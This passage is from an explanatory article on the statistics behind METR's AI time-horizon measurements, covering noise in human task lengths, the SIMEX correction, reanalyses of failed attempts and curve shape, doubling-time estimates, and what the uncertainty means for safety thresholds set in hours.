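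However, if a suite has no task above eight hours, a horizon above eight hours is an extrapolation, because the model's curve is still above 50% at the length of the longest task. The cap also doesn't correct for a two-hour task that METR has listed at six hours.

### Why noise lengthens the longest tasks

Random errors make the longest listed lengths too high on average, as in the earlier example of two-hour tasks measured at more than six hours. The size of the effect depends on how large these errors are relative to the true differences in task length.

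Suppose the true lengths in a suite follow a log-normal distribution centered on one hour, with 80% of them between about five minutes and 13 hours. That is a standard deviation of 2 on the natural-log scale. The best guess for a task's true log length is its listed log length multiplied by:

2² / (2² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the listed length, which is 1.05 for a researcher estimate and 0.78 divided by √n for n successful attempts. A task listed at 16 hours would then have these typical true lengths:

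| Basis for the 16 hours | Typical true length |
|---|---|
| Researcher estimate | 8.8 hours |
| One successful attempt | 11.1 hours |
| Four successful attempts | 14.5 hours |

For a model whose 50% horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, this noise raises that horizon in two ways. First, when the model completes a four-hour task that METR has listed at 16 hours, the fit counts it as a success at 16 hours. Second, noise mixes hard and easy tasks at every listed length, which flattens the fitted curve. Because the suite has few very long tasks to pull the curve down, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The same flattening lowers the 80% horizon.

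### Estimating the result without noise

METR can't remove the noise from its task lengths, but it can add more and see what happens. The technique is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". In its March analysis, METR applied it in four steps:

1. It multiplied the task lengths by random factors, using the noise levels it had measured for baselines and estimates. It left the SWAA times unchanged.
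2. It created 200 altered datasets for each amount of added noise and calculated every model's horizon from each dataset.
3. It fitted a curve to the relationship between added noise and the average change in horizon: new horizon / original horizon = e^(kλ). Here λ is the added noise variance as a multiple of the variance already present, and k is the model's sensitivity to noise.
4. It set λ to −1, which corresponds to removing the original noise.

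For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours and 38 minutes. That result implies a k of about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance would raise the horizon by about 57% on average. But when METR simulated adding as much noise as it thought the data already contained, 95% of the simulations fell between no change and a 150% increase.

The last step also assumes that a curve continues below the dataset's own noise level, where no data can be collected. METR couldn't rule out a correction of anywhere from 0% to 60% for the best models. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction was small.

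SIMEX is more convincing in combination with METR's other tests of Opus 4.6. The cap and common-slope figures without the noise correction are calculated from METR's percentages:

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Task lengths capped at eight hours | About 10 to 11 h |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
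| Standard fit, corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min |
| Same slope, corrected for noise | 7 h 51 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The noise correction lowers the common-slope result by only 6%, and the two methods then nearly agree. The common-slope method also made the best predictions for tasks left out of the fitting. These results suggest that about eight hours was a better estimate than 12 for this suite. But they all rely on the same tasks and human times, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias.

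The choice of tasks mattered as much as the noise. Dropping the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mostly because the model did very well on the five RE-Bench tasks. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis.

### ErnestScribbler's reanalysis

SIMEX deals with noise but ignores failed attempts. ErnestScribbler included both in an independent reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, with the code.

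ErnestScribbler changed METR's standard fit to use the information in failed attempts and to account for the small number of attempts per task and the extra uncertainty of tasks with estimated lengths. The reanalysis carried these uncertainties through to the models' horizons and the doubling time.

Counting the failed attempts that METR filters out raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, equivalent to 70 to 110 days of progress at a doubling time of 196 days. This is the clearest available measure of how much the filter matters. The increase is smaller than the near doubling in the earlier example of four people, where half of the attempts failed.

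The confidence intervals around the horizons became 14% wider. If the uncertainty in human times is independent of the uncertainty METR already counts, the squares of the two widths add, and the human times alone would give an interval a little over half as wide as METR's original one. So random error in the baselines is substantial, but the original interval, which mainly reflects the limited choice of tasks, already covers most of the total uncertainty.

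A systematic error has a much larger effect. If every task length were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes could then be between about an hour and a half and eight hours. This error is hypothetical, and ErnestScribbler didn't find that METR's times are wrong by that much.

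The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected from the earlier arithmetic. Even if counting failures left GPT-2's horizon unchanged and raised the newest model's by 47%, it would add only about half a doubling to a trend of 12 or more.

The one bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test is that stronger baseliners may have been given harder tasks. This bias wouldn't have to be extreme to exceed the 10% found in the other tests. If the people who did the ten-hour tasks were about 1.6 times as fast as those who did the ten-minute tasks, the true doubling time over that range would be 10% shorter than the measured one. For the same effect over the suite's whole 10,000-fold range of task lengths, the people who did the longest tasks would have to be about 2.8 times as fast as those who did the shortest. That seems less likely within a single pool of contractors,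 though METR's own employees did the shortest tasks.

### A bend in the scale

All these tests change the human times but keep METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The October 2026 study by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested that assumption on TH1.1. It replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces:

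log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

Here p is an AI system's probability of success, α is its ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve f is the same for every system and cannot slope downward, but the data determine the rest of its shape.

The result was the nearly flat stretch mentioned earlier, between about two and 30 minutes, where a task's human time barely predicts how hard it is for AI.

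To check that their more flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve on four and predicted the results on the fifth. The new method predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from a few systems of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these systems' revised horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The bend made hardly any difference for the strongest systems.

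The bend therefore affects the middle of the historical chart more than its latest points. The trend is still exponential, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that.

The study also compared METR's horizons with the estimates of α, which measure ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the two were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how AI ability has grown on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are hard to take literally.

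There may be other bends beyond the range that METR has measured. Tasks that take people a week or a month could be barely harder for AI than tasks that take a day, or much harder, and an analysis that assumes a straight line wouldn't show which.

### Which way each error pushes

The errors from the different stages of baselining don't all point in the same direction:

| Feature of the method | Effect on horizons | Effect on apparent progress |
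|---|---|---|
| Leaving out failed attempts | Too short, especially for the best models | Too slow |
| Faster people on harder tasks, if this happens | Too short for the best models | Too slow |
| Reading and setup time on short tasks | Too long, especially for weaker models | Too slow |
| Random errors in the longest lengths | Too long for the best models | Too fast |
| Paying testers more for longer reported hours | Too long for the best models | Too fast |
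| Too few specialists on long tasks, if Witkin is right | Too long for the best models | Too fast |
| Baseliners who are more skilled than average | Too short | Little change |
| Baseliners who lack an employee's context | Too long | Too slow, if the lost time is similar on every task |

For Opus 4.6, the corrections for failures and noise might roughly cancel. Raising its horizon by 28% to 47% for failures and lowering it by 36% for noise would leave it 6% to 18% below the published figure. But METR's range for the noise correction is 0% to 60%, so the combined result could be anywhere from about half to almost one and a half times the published horizon.

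Several of the errors also haven't been measured. Nobody has published how much faster the people on the harder tasks were, or how much testers exaggerated their hours, if they did. These two errors would work in opposite directions, but we can't assume they cancel out without knowing their sizes.

Even if the errors did balance, they would do so in only one suite. Leaving out failed attempts shortens the task lengths that METR has measured, but most of the longest tasks in TH1.1 have estimated lengths. These estimates are noisier and don't come from averaging successful times. Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 therefore probably weakened the error that makes progress look too slow and strengthened one that makes it look too fast. The next suite will have a different mixture of measured and estimated lengths.

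### How fast horizons are doubling

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 207 days for models released between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The doubling time was 204 days when they used the 80% horizon instead.

By January 2026, with newer models included, METR's estimate of the long-run doubling time was 196 days, or about six and a half months, on both TH1 and TH1.1. The two estimates match partly because METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and reused their old horizons. Still, the long-run trend didn't change even though GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half in the same update.

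Recent progress has been faster. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss estimates a doubling time of about four months from the TH1.1 data, which begin with GPT-4 in 2023. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Errors in the human times probably can't explain all of the acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes and Opus 4.6, released almost three years later, a horizon of 12 hours. That is 7.5 doublings, compared with about 5.4 at the long-run pace. To remove the difference, the human times for the long tasks would have to be about four times too high relative to those for the short tasks. A single estimate can easily be wrong by that much, but the average for the long tasks would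 be that far off only if the estimates shared a large bias. METR's noise correction for Opus 4.6 would account for about a third of the gap. GPT-4's horizon is also an unreliable starting point for this comparison, because it lies in the flat part of Nguyen and Fithian's curve.

### The slope, a single horizon and a risk threshold

The long-run slope is the most reliable of METR's results. Any known error would have to grow considerably over a very wide range of task lengths to change the slope by more than about 10%. A 10% change would move a forecast eight doublings ahead by only about five months.

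The trend's future course is a much bigger uncertainty, and better baselines wouldn't resolve it. Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to the TH1.1 data, and they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR's January note cites the AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding. Changing only the assumption about how quickly successive doublings become easier can move the model's date from 2028 to 2050.

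The growth rate over a few months is much less reliable. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. Going from five hours to 12 in that time implies a doubling time of two months. If Opus 4.6's horizon is corrected for noise, to 7 hours and 38 minutes, but Opus 4.5's is not, the doubling time is four months.

A single model's horizon is uncertain by at least a factor of two in each direction. METR published a figure of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the January note, it was unclear whether the true value was nearer three and a half hours or six and a half. Comparisons between two models on the same suite are more precise because the two estimates share most of their errors, but it still makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or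 20% ahead of the last one.

These uncertainties make it harder to tie safety measures to a number of hours. Suppose a developer had promised extra precautions for any model with a horizon above three hours. GPT-5 would have been below the limit on TH1, at 138 minutes, and above it on TH1.1, at 214 minutes. If the human times were wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the developer's models could reach a true three-hour horizon about eight months before or after the measured date if horizons grew at their long-run pace, or about five months if they grew at the more recent pace.

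A threshold in hours therefore needs to specify the task suite and the method for calculating human times, and someone has to recalculate it when either changes. It also needs a safety margin. In March 2026, Opus 4.6's published horizon was 12 hours, but Cotra's 95% interval extended to 66 hours. A developer with a limit of 40 hours, one working week, would have seen no reason to act based on the central estimate, but would already have had to act based on the upper end of the interval.
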